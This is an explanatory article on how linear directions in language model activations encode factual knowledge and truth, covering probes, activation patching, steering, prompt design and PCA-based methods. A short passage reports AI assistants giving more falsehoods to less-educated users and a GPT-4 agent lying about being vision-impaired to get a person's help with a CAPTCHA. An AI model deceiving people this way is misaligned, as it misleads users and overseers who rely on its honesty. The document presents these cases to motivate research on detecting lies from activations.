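# Linear directions in language model activations that encode factual knowledge

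## What does it mean for a direction in activations to encode a fact?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. In doing so, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Each list is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, and researchers have found straight lines through this space along which the points fall in order of some fact. For example, true statements lie towards one end of one such line and false statements towards the other, while the names of cities run from south to north along a different line. Researchers commonly say that the direction of such a line "encodes" the fact. This may mean only that an observer can read the fact off the numbers, or it may mean that the network uses the fact when it produces its next word, and testing these two claims requires different experiments.

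### From text to activations

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design used by modern language models, each layer has two parts: attention, which carries information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

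Each token position has one running vector, called the residual stream (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers wrote. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer, and in most work on factual knowledge it is the residual stream at that point. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the layers to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the individual entries have no special standing. This is a good reason to look for directions that stand for a fact rather than individual entries.

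The information an activation can carry also depends on its position in the text, because attention lets each position draw on itself and earlier positions but not later ones (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). In "The city of Paris is in Poland.", the activation at "Paris" can carry the information that Paris is in France, but only activations from "Poland" onwards can carry the information that the sentence is false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, therefore take their activations at the end of the statement, over the closing punctuation.

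### Scores and linear probes

In a made-up model whose activations have only two entries, the direction might be v = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation at the full stop of "The city of Paris is in France." might be (3, 1). The sentence's score is the dot product of the two, which multiplies the entries pairwise and adds the results: 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If the sentence with "Poland" in place of "France" gives (1, −2), its score is 1 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −1.0, and a threshold such as 0.5 separates the two. Because v has length 1, the score is how far the activation lies along v. It ignores movement at right angles to v, so the point (−1, 4) also scores 2.6 even though it is far from (3, 1).

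A linear probe is a classifier built on such a score. It has one weight for each entry of the activation and a constant that sets the threshold, and a researcher fits these numbers to labelled examples without changing the language model. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed using probes to take measurements at many points in image-recognition networks. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error fell almost continuously from 99% at the input to 31% at the last stage they measured. Later layers can't hold more information about the photograph, since each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, but they put the information in a form that a linear probe can use more easily. Alain and Bengio give the example of a printout of an image file's bytes, which contains more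 information than a picture of a lion but would not warn anyone of the danger. A probe can also do well without the network having learned the concept. In a small network for handwritten digits, random, untrained layers already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

A probe with thousands of weights may also fit its training examples by chance. Researchers therefore test it on held-out examples, which come from the same source but were not used to fit the probe. A harder test uses out-of-distribution examples, which differ in topic or form. For example, a probe fitted to sentences about cities might be tested on negated sentences or on claims about Spanish vocabulary.

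The usual measures are accuracy, the share of examples that fall on the correct side of the threshold, and AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three true statements score 2.6, 1.4 and 0.3, and three false ones score 0.8, 0.1 and −1.0. With the threshold at 0.5, four of the six fall on the correct side, so accuracy is 67%. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, so AUROC is 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Moving the threshold to −2 lowers accuracy to 50% but leaves AUROC the same, because AUROC doesn't use a threshold. This makes AUROC useful when a direction still separates true from false statements on new data but the original threshold no longer fits.

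### Patching and steering

None of these tests alters the model, so none can show that the model uses what the probe reads. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between forming a representation and using it, which it says the literature often conflates. A model forms a linear representation of a feature if some linear map recovers the feature from the activation with tolerably small error. It also uses that representation only if changing the activation produces the corresponding change in the model's output.

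Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second, similar prompt, replaces a chosen activation with the saved one, and lets the computation continue. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When the layer-20 activation at "Tower" from a run about the Eiffel Tower replaces the corresponding activation in the Colosseum run, the model predicts "Paris".

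Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patching result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. If one prompt mentions the Colosseum and the other the Louvre, patching locates the activations that deal with the landmark. If one is in English and the other in Italian, it locates those that deal with the language. It also matters which run the activation comes from. If an activation from the intact run restores the right answer in the corrupted run, it is sufficient for the behaviour. If an activation from the corrupted run destroys the answer in the intact run, the activation it replaced was necessary. Neither result implies the other. For example, when the model needs two components together, corrupting either one damages the answer, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

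Steering changes an activation along a single direction, whereas patching replaces the whole activation. In the form that *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes, the researcher adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, without changing the model's parameters, and the remaining layers process the altered state. In the two-dimensional example, adding 4v to the activation of the false statement turns (1, −2) into (3.4, 1.2) and raises its score from −1.0 to 3.0. One can also remove a direction by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it, as Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) do in *Representation Engineering*. This turns (1, −2) into (1.6, −1.2), which scores 0. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several reports that steering is fragile and highly sensitive to its strength, so a failed attempt is rather weak evidence that the model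 does not use a direction.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that a direction can encode a fact goes back to word vectors, which a small network learns, one for each word, by predicting the words nearby. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reports that the vector for "King", minus that for "Man", plus that for "Woman", lands closest to "Queen". *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) gives a factual example, in which "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" lands closest to "Paris", although the network was trained without labels identifying capitals. The vector from a country to its capital was therefore roughly the same each time. The best of the 300-dimensional models compared in that paper solved only 61% of the analogies, even though the search for the nearest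 word left out the words in the question, which makes the test easier. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, reached 75% on one collection of analogies and less than 30% on a larger one.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) stated the idea for neural networks in general and popularized the name "linear representation hypothesis". On this view, an activation is a sum of directions, one for each feature of the input, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The paper's main theoretical argument is that most of a network's computation is linear, so a later layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction.

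Under the strong version of the hypothesis, every feature a network uses is a direction, but there are counterexamples, such as models that place the days of the week on a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false". The weak version, that some features are directions, has ample support but is hard to refute, because any counterexample can be dismissed as a feature the claim doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify a model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature can decide the result. In a model trained on Othello moves, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

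The directions need not be at right angles to one another. Suppose "cat" lies along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), and a text has "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1. Its activation is (2.6, 0.8). A probe with weights (1, −0.75) recovers exactly 2 for "cat", and a probe with weights (0, 1.25) recovers exactly 1 for "happy". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use the same pair of features to show why this works: each feature's probe must be at right angles to the other feature's direction, but the two feature directions need not be at right angles to each other. The best weights for reading a feature can therefore differ from the direction along which the model writes it, which matters when using a probe's weights to steer the model.

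When features outnumber dimensions, linear readouts cannot recover all of them exactly. A network may instead store them along nearly perpendicular directions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. Each active feature then adds a small error to the readings of the others, which is tolerable when few are active at once. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m features are active, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough. For a fixed k, the number of features a network can store therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

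### Content, truth value and knowing the answer

A direction may encode the content of a fact, such as which country a city is in. Researchers often write such facts as a subject, a relation and an object, for instance (Miles Davis, plays, trumpet). *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which a single linear map approximated the computation a model uses to get from the subject and relation to the object. Content can take many values, so there may be a separate direction for each country. For a quantity such as latitude, there may be one direction along which the score rises with the quantity.

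Truth value is a property of a whole statement, which is either true or false whatever its topic. Marks and Tegmark use it to mean only whether a statement is factually correct ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" is false), and distinguish this from answering questions correctly or following instructions. The activation at "Paris" may encode France whether the sentence correctly places Paris in France or wrongly places it in another country. The sentence's truth value depends on whether the encoded country matches the one the sentence names.

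A direction may also separate the questions a model can answer from those it cannot. The fact encoded is then about the model, since an obscure footballer has a definite birthplace, but one model may be able to give it while another cannot. The labels for such a probe have to come from asking the model the questions and grading its answers. The probe might succeed by detecting only how familiar a name is, even if the direction carries no information about the answer.

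### Truth, belief and honesty

A statement's truth depends on the world, but a language model believes a statement, if the word applies to such models, when it represents the statement as true and relies on it in producing text. Researchers dispute whether a probe can reveal such a state. Zou and colleagues define a truthful model as one that avoids asserting false statements, and an honest model as one that asserts what it believes. Suppose a model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia. Answering "Sydney" would be honest but wrong, while answering "Canberra" because the user seems to expect it would be dishonest, even though the answer is true.

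A false answer can come from a lack of knowledge or from dishonesty, and checking the answer against the facts cannot show which. Probes have a similar problem. A researcher who labels statements by whether they are actually true is looking for a direction that tracks truth, which can match the model's beliefs only where the model is right. This is one reason to prefer statements so simple that the model very probably understands whether they are true, as Marks and Tegmark do.

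Dishonesty in this sense is also the main reason to read facts from a model's activations instead of asking it. Training rewards a model for likely continuations and for replies that human raters prefer, and either can be false. Marks and Tegmark cite Perez and colleagues' finding that AI assistants produced more falsehoods when the prompt contained the biography of a less-educated user. They also describe an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that got a person to help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out of websites, by pretending to be a human with impaired vision. The text exposed this lie because the agent had written in its scratchpad that it should not reveal that it was a robot. But a model may not write down its reasons, and asking it about a doubtful answer only produces more text from the same model. Activations provide a different kind of evidence, available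 before the model replies, as long as the model represents the fact while it processes the text.

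## How do prompts make a model represent a fact where it can be read?

Researchers can read a fact from a model's activations only if the model represents it while processing the prompt, and the prompt's wording affects whether and where it does. The same fact can appear as a blank to fill, a complete statement, a question with an answer, or a statement that follows an instruction to lie. Each of these prompts leaves different information at different tokens, so the prompt partly determines what a direction in the activations can mean.

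### Filling in a blank

Early work tested language models for factual knowledge only through the words they produced. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) gave models sentences such as "Dante was born in ___" and checked whether they ranked the right word first. Its benchmark, LAMA, consists of subject-relation-object facts, with one hand-written template for each relation. BERT-large, which predicts a missing word from the text on both sides, ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time on average over the 41 relations in the largest collection, compared with 22.0% for always guessing a relation's most frequent answer. For one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, it reached 74.5%. Petroni and colleagues treat such scores as a lower bound on how much factual knowledge a model contains, since a different template sometimes drew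 better answers about the same relation.

Small additions to these prompts could also make the answers less accurate. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes prompts that begin with a misleading word, such as "Talk? Birds can ___", and others that contain a negation. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, reports that BERT's accuracy dropped steeply when researchers added negation words or irrelevant statements.

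An unfinished sentence has no truth value, so its activations cannot show whether the model represents it as true. In *Enhancing Fact Retrieval in PLMs through Truthfulness*, Youssef, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) therefore filled each blank with the model's top candidates and ran each completed sentence through the model. They applied a linear probe to the last token's activation and chose the highest-ranked candidate that the probe classified as true. This raised the accuracy of BERT-base, a smaller version of BERT, from 29.3% to 39.0% on the LAMA benchmark. Accuracy rose only to 34.2% when the probe was trained on data with different common answers, so part of the larger gain may have come from the probe learning which answers are frequent.

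### Statements and pairs of answers

The simplest prompt for reading truth from activations is a bare statement, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine." Marks and Tegmark put nothing before their statements when they looked for truth directions, to avoid priming the models to consider whether the statements were true. But the model is still only predicting the next token, and the topic of the sentence may matter more for this than its truth.

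Many large cities are in China, so if false statements about which country a city is in named each country equally often, most statements ending in "China" would be true. A probe could then score well by detecting the country rather than whether the statement is true. Marks and Tegmark avoided this by drawing the countries in the false statements with the same frequencies as in the true ones.

Another approach is to give the model the same question twice, once with each possible answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turn "Are cats mammals?" into a contrast pair by adding "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other. They take the activation at the last token of each. The two texts differ in their final word and in whether the answer is correct. Only the second difference matters, so they remove the first by subtracting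 the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and likewise for the "No" texts.

Suppose a model's activations have two entries, where the first depends on the final word and the second on whether the answer is correct. The average activation is then (5, 0) for the "Yes" texts below and (−5, 0) for the "No" texts.

| Text | Activation | After subtracting the average |
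|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are cats reptiles? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are cats reptiles? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

Only the difference between correct and incorrect answers remains. This requires some questions whose right answer is "Yes" and some whose right answer is "No". If the right answer were always "Yes", the averages would be (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and subtracting them would also erase the difference between correct and incorrect answers. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their datasets and used 8 to 13 wordings for each dataset to make the results depend less on any one wording.

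A direction found from question-answer pairs might differ from one found from statements. Marks and Tegmark do not count "What country is Paris in? France" as having a truth value, because it is a question followed by a correct answer and makes no claim on its own.

### Templates for concepts and functions

Zou and colleagues ask the model about the property they want to find. Their template for truthfulness begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer:", gives a question and an answer, and ends "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The model's next word should describe the amount, so the activation at the last token is a natural place to look for it. In a similar experiment on how pleasant a situation is, accuracy fell considerably when they gave the model the descriptions without the template.

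This is a template for a concept, by which Zou and colleagues mean a property of a text that the model can represent, such as its truthfulness or the risk it describes. It asks the same question about different texts. They use another template for a function, which is something the model does, such as being honest or seeking power. This template varies the instruction instead of the text. For honesty, one version of the user's message is "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world." and the other replaces "an honest person" with "a dishonest person". The same true statement follows in both versions, presented as the model's reply.

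Concepts and functions also call for activations from different tokens. For a concept, each text provides one activation, usually from the end of the template. For a function, such as honesty, Zou and colleagues collect activations throughout the response, because the model has to be honest or dishonest at every token it writes. Formally, they cut the response after each token in turn and take the last activation each time. In a model whose tokens draw only on earlier ones, this gives the same activations as reading every position in a single run. A ten-token response therefore gives ten pairs of activations, each pair containing one activation from each version of the instruction.

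Zou and colleagues subtract one activation in each pair from the other, then use principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most. Subtraction tends to cancel whatever the two texts share, so a pair should differ only in the target property. If every pair combined a true sentence about chemistry with a false one about football, the direction might separate the two topics and still appear to detect truth. In random pairs the topic difference varies from pair to pair, so no single topic need dominate. Zou and colleagues found that random pairs often worked well enough, though closely matched ones could work better, and that 5 to 128 pairs were typically sufficient.

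### Which token and which layer

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to find where Meta's LLaMA-2-13B holds information about a statement's truth. Their prompt opened with two labelled examples, including "The city of Tokyo is in Japan. This statement is: TRUE", and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the last statement true. They patched activations from the Toronto version into the Chicago version, one token and layer at a time, and measured how far each patch moved the prediction from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

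Patching activations had an effect in three places. Patching the city's name had a large effect in the earlier layers, presumably because these activations encode which city it is. Patching the last token of the prompt had a large effect in later layers, where the activation already encodes the answer. When Marks and Tegmark applied the model's output step directly to this activation, the top words included "true" and "TRUE". Patching also had an effect between these two places, on the statement's last word and full stop.

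The activations at the end of the statement are the best place to look for its truth value. They come after both the city and the country, so they can combine the two, and changing them changes the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark describe this as summarization, in which the model gathers information about a clause at the punctuation that closes it. Later tokens can then get the information from one place. The full stop is also a better place to read than the last word because it is the same token in every statement. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

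The experiment does not prove that these activations encode truth. The two prompts differ in both the city and the truth of the statement, so the activations at the full stop might just carry the city's identity, which later layers compare with "Canada". Marks and Tegmark hypothesize that the activations encode truth and test this with other experiments. The location of the summary also depends on the model and the text. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 summarized at the full stop, but the 70-billion-parameter version did so for statements about cities and not for statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

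The concept template repeats the word "truthfulness" after the answer, so one can read the activations at that word or at the last token. Zou and colleagues compared these positions on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and added a user's guess about the answer to some prompts. In the 13-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2, the guess lowered accuracy from 49.7% to 37.8% at the last token, but only from 56.8% to 56.2% at the token "truth". In the 70-billion-parameter version, accuracy fell by about six points at both. For answers that a model has written itself, *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports consistent trends across three positions: the last token of the whole answer, the token just before the words that give the exact answer, and the last token of those words.

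There is no single best layer either. Burns and colleagues used the last layer for simplicity, although middle layers sometimes worked better. Marks and Tegmark used the latest layer at which patching the end of the statement still had a clear effect, which was layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Other researchers choose the layer where the variance between true and false statements is largest relative to the variance within each group. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that this ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer Meta model with 32 layers, a probe separated true from false statements about cities almost perfectly from layer 4, while arithmetic needed much later layers. But at layer 4 the same probe almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, so high accuracy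 on one kind of statement is not enough to justify choosing a layer.

### Adding a question to a statement

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, measured how much a question changes the activations. They took true and false statements on six topics, including animals, companies and chemical elements, and gave them to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2. They did this once with the bare statement and once followed by "Is the above statement correct?". For each topic they computed the difference in means, the vector θ from the average activation of the false statements to the average activation of the true ones. They then calculated

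R = (variance of the activations along θ) / (total variance of the activations).

A higher R means that truth accounts for more of the differences between activations. R averaged 0.07 for bare statements. Zhang and colleagues also tried ten wordings of the question, most suggested by GPT-4o, and these gave values from 0.09 to 0.15. The highest came from "Does the statement '[statement]' accurately reflect the truth?".

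Adding the question "Is the above statement correct?" also brought the directions for different topics closer together. Zhang and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. For bare statements, the similarity between two topics ranged from 0.25 to 0.70 and averaged 0.46 over the 15 pairs of topics. With the question added, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 and averaged 0.79.

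This made a direction found on one topic much better at classifying statements on other topics. With bare statements, a difference-in-means probe classified only 55.7% of statements on new topics correctly, not much better than guessing. The wording with the highest R raised this to 75.2%, and all ten wordings gave between 69% and 77%. R was a helpful but imperfect guide to the best wording, since the most accurate one ranked only seventh on R. Zhang and colleagues ran these tests on the final layer, but the question also helped at the middle layer, where it raised accuracy from 51.7% to 79.2%. Negated statements remained difficult even with the question, which raised the accuracy of a probe trained on affirmative statements from 49.5% to only 55.5%.

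### Does the prompt create the representation?

A prompt with such a large effect may create the representation that the researcher hopes to find. This problem is more serious if the added text varies with the property under study. The question "Is the above statement correct?" is the same for every statement, so it contains no information about which ones are true. If the activations for true and false statements separate only after this question, the difference must come from the statements and the model's parameters. But the separation might not have existed without the question.

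The evidence is weaker when the prompt instructs the model to be honest or dishonest, because the instruction varies with the property being measured. Zou and colleagues used an honesty direction to identify which of the two instructions a new example contained, with over 90% accuracy, but a direction that only registered the word "dishonest" in the prompt could do the same. They therefore also tried it on scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to, and found a visible difference between an honest answer and a lie. This is a better test, but they showed only a few such scenarios, and the detector also responded when the model was merely discussing the consequences of lying.

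A method can detect unrelated text in the prompt instead of the property it is meant to find. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Methods that use no labels often detected which word had been added instead of the reviewer's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that there is no principled reason to prefer any particular prompt.

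A question can also lead a probe to read the answer the model is about to give. In the patching experiment, the last token of the prompt already encoded "TRUE" or "FALSE", and a template that ends with a question puts the probe at the same kind of position. Zhang and colleagues compared their probes with the model's own choice between "Yes" and "No", which was right for only 61.7% of statements. This suggests that the activations contain more than the model's answer. However, Zhang and colleagues took the more probable word as the model's choice, so a model that generally favours one word would score badly even if its probabilities separated true from false statements well.

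Poulis and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the truth direction depends on whether the probe reads a point where the model is about to answer. They compared bare statements with a prompt that puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth directions from the two formats were nearly at right angles, although different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference. But when they kept the question and removed "Answer:", the probe read the end of the statement again, and the direction was close to the one for bare statements. Most of the change therefore seems to come from moving the probe to a point where the model is about to answer.

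They also replaced the question with "Read the following sentence." or the meaningless "Green table running bright." and kept "Answer:" at the end. These prompts also moved the direction, but less than asking the model to judge the statement did. So some of a question's effect comes from the extra text and the cue to answer rather than from what the question asks.

For checking finished text, it may not matter if a question creates the representation, because one can add the same question every time. It matters more for detecting a lie while a model is writing, when the text contains no such question, so a direction used for this needs testing on text without the template. Even then, the surrounding text can interfere. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that earlier sentences often changed a probe's output for a statement, even when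 they should have been irrelevant to its truth.

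## How does principal component analysis find a direction?

Once a researcher has chosen a prompt, a token and a layer, each text gives one activation. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels and finds the direction along which these activations vary most, whatever causes the variation. It therefore finds a truth direction only if truth causes more variation than anything else, and most of the work is preparing data for which this holds.

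### The mathematics

Take n activations x₁, …, xₙ, each with d entries. PCA first centres them by subtracting their average μ from each. For a vector v of length 1, the score of a centred activation is v · (xᵢ − μ). These scores average zero, so their variance is the average of their squares, which equals

vᵀCv, where C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

The covariance matrix C has d rows and d columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry of the activations, and each number off the diagonal measures how much two entries rise and fall together.

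The first principal component is the v of length 1 that makes vᵀCv as large as possible. An eigenvector of C is a vector u that C only rescales, so Cu = λu, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. A covariance matrix has d eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and the variance along each one is its eigenvalue. Any other v is a mixture of these eigenvectors, and the variance along it is a weighted average of their eigenvalues. Since a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, the first component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second component is the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, so the largest divided by their sum is the share of the variance along the first component.

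Software often avoids computing the covariance matrix, which has 26 million entries when each activation vector has 5,120. It can instead use singular value decomposition, an equivalent method that *Applying stability selection to consistently estimate sparse principal components* describes for molecular data. If X is the matrix whose rows are the centred activations, its decomposition is X = UDVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and D has non-zero numbers only on its diagonal. The covariance matrix is then C = XᵀX/n = V(D²/n)Vᵀ, so the columns of V are the eigenvectors of C. If s is the largest number in D, the variance along the first component is s²/n.

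The first component is a weighted sum of the centred data points. Five points span at most four dimensions after centring, so PCA can only return a direction within those four, even if the full space has 5,120. An accidental feature of the five texts can then easily determine the result. PCA also does not determine the direction's sign, because the data have the same variance along v and −v, so it cannot identify which end corresponds to true statements.

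### Whole activations and differences

Researchers apply PCA to the activations themselves mainly to visualize them. In an online companion to their paper, Marks and Tegmark reduce activations with 5,120 entries to their first two components and plot each statement as a point. The plot separates true statements from false ones only if the statements are otherwise similar. For example, their statements about companies follow three different templates, and the top two components mostly encode which template a statement uses.

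To extract a direction, researchers more often apply PCA to the differences in activations between paired texts. Subtraction helps only if the texts in each pair are matched. When the pairs are random, the covariance matrix of the differences is on average twice that of the activations, and doubling a matrix doesn't change its eigenvectors. PCA on random pairs should therefore find roughly the same direction as PCA on the activations, though chance and any rescaling of the differences may change the result.

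### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has four matched pairs of true and false statements and, for each pair, subtracts the false statement's activation from the true statement's. The differences are (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, −1), where the first entry reflects truth and the second reflects something irrelevant, such as sentence length.

PCA does not find the truth direction here, even though the truth entry is the larger one in every pair, because that entry is always the same and centring removes whatever is constant. The average difference is (2, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −1). All the remaining variance lies along the second axis, so the first component is the irrelevant feature.

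Reversing the subtraction in some of the pairs fixes this. If we reverse the second and fourth, the differences become (2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (−2, 1), which average zero, so centring doesn't change them. The variance is now 4 along the truth axis and 1 along the other, so the first component is the truth axis. However, this works only when truth is the larger source of variation. If the irrelevant entries were 3s instead of 1s, the variance along the irrelevant axis would be 9, and the first component would be that axis again.

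| Differences | Variance along truth axis | Variance along other axis | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, −1) | 0 | 1 | Irrelevant feature |
| (2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) | 4 | 1 | Truth |
| (2, 3), (−2, −3), (2, −3), (−2, 3) | 4 | 9 | Irrelevant feature |

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, point out that if every difference is the same vector, the differences have no variance and the first component is undefined. Their formula for PCA subtracts in the same order in every pair. They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using pairs of answers in which one showed willingness to accept correction and the other did not. The component PCA found was nearly at right angles to the direction along which the two kinds of answer differed. This result is expected from the first row, so it is evidence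 against PCA on differences that all run the same way, but weaker evidence against PCA with some signs reversed.

*EasySteer* (2025), a software toolkit for steering, includes a variant that avoids the problem differently. It subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both activations, then applies PCA. If the difference in a pair is δ, this leaves δ/2 and −δ/2, so every difference appears once with each sign. For the pairs in the first row, the variances become 1 and 0.25, and the first component is the truth axis. If the 1s were 3s, the first component would still be the irrelevant axis.

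### Linear artificial tomography

Zou and colleagues named their method linear artificial tomography, by analogy with brain scans. They put texts into a template for a concept or a function, collect the activations, and then fit a linear model, mainly using PCA on differences between activations.

For a concept such as truthfulness, Representation Engineering pairs the texts at random by default. It subtracts one text's activations from the other's, normalizes each difference and runs PCA on the results, taking the first component as the reading vector. With random pairs and equal numbers of true and false texts, the signs of the differences are already mixed. About a quarter are true minus false, a quarter are false minus true, and half come from two texts with the same truth value.

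For a function such as honesty, each pair consists of an activation under the honest instruction, A⁺, and one under the dishonest instruction, A⁻. The differences A⁺ᵢ − A⁻ᵢ would all point the same way, so Zou and colleagues reverse every other one, as in the second row of the table. They apply PCA to (−1)ⁱ(A⁺ᵢ − A⁻ᵢ), where i is the number of the pair.

After PCA, Zou and colleagues use labelled examples to choose the layer and the sign of the reading vector. To set the sign, they score labelled texts with the vector and multiply it by −1 if the scores are reversed relative to the labels. They call the procedure unsupervised because the PCA step uses no labels, but the finished detector depends on them. In a model with 32 layers, the labels select one of 64 candidate directions, two signs for each layer. This leaves far less room for overfitting than training a probe with thousands of weights,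 but the detector still needs testing on held-out examples.

To score a new text, they put it into the same template, take the activation at the same token and layer, normalize it with the values from the training data, and compute its dot product with the reading vector. For a multiple-choice question, they score each possible answer this way and choose the one with the highest score.

### The top-component method

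Burns and colleagues also applied PCA to differences, but ordered their pairs by the final word instead of by truth, always subtracting the activation of the "No" text from that of the "Yes" text. "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others, so the part of the difference due to truth changes sign from pair to pair, while the part due to the final word stays the same. They centre the "Yes" and "No" activations separately, which has the same effect as centring the differences. This removes the part due to the final word, whereas centring in the worked example removed the part due to truth.

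Reversing the signs of some differences would therefore lead PCA to the wrong direction in this design. In the earlier example about cats, the first axis encodes the final word and the second encodes truth. The difference is (10, 2) when "Yes" is right and (10, −2) when "No" is right. Centring leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2), so PCA finds the truth axis. But if there are two pairs of each kind and one of each is reversed, the average is zero and centring removes nothing. PCA then finds the final-word axis, because the variance is 100 along that axis and only 4 along the truth axis.

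After finding the first component, Burns and colleagues put the differences that scored above 0 in one group and the rest in the other. PCA does not show which group is "Yes", so they evaluated the method using whichever assignment was more accurate. On ten datasets, including film reviews, general questions and story endings, the method averaged 70.1% accuracy over five models, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, averaged 67.2%. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

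The average covers results from 60.8% for GPT-J to 78.8% for UnifiedQA, a model built for answering questions. Burns and colleagues left out a sixth model, T0, because its training had covered nine of the ten datasets. T0 is the most informative case for judging PCA because its activations encoded the information linearly, but often not along the direction of greatest variance. A probe trained with labels reached 90.5% on those activations, and the model's own adjusted answers did equally well, but the top component reached only 65.3%.

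The method came close to contrast-consistent search, the main proposal in the same paper, which looks for a direction whose scores are logically consistent and which averaged 71.2%. *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* gives a reason. Let a and b be the centred scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts. The variance of the difference is then

Var(a − b) = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab],

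where E means the average over pairs. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, and the last adds most when the two scores in a pair have opposite signs. PCA on contrast pairs thus already favours directions that give confident and opposite verdicts on "Yes" and "No". Schouten and Bloem (2025) later recast contrast-consistent search itself as an eigenvector problem and obtained similar accuracy.

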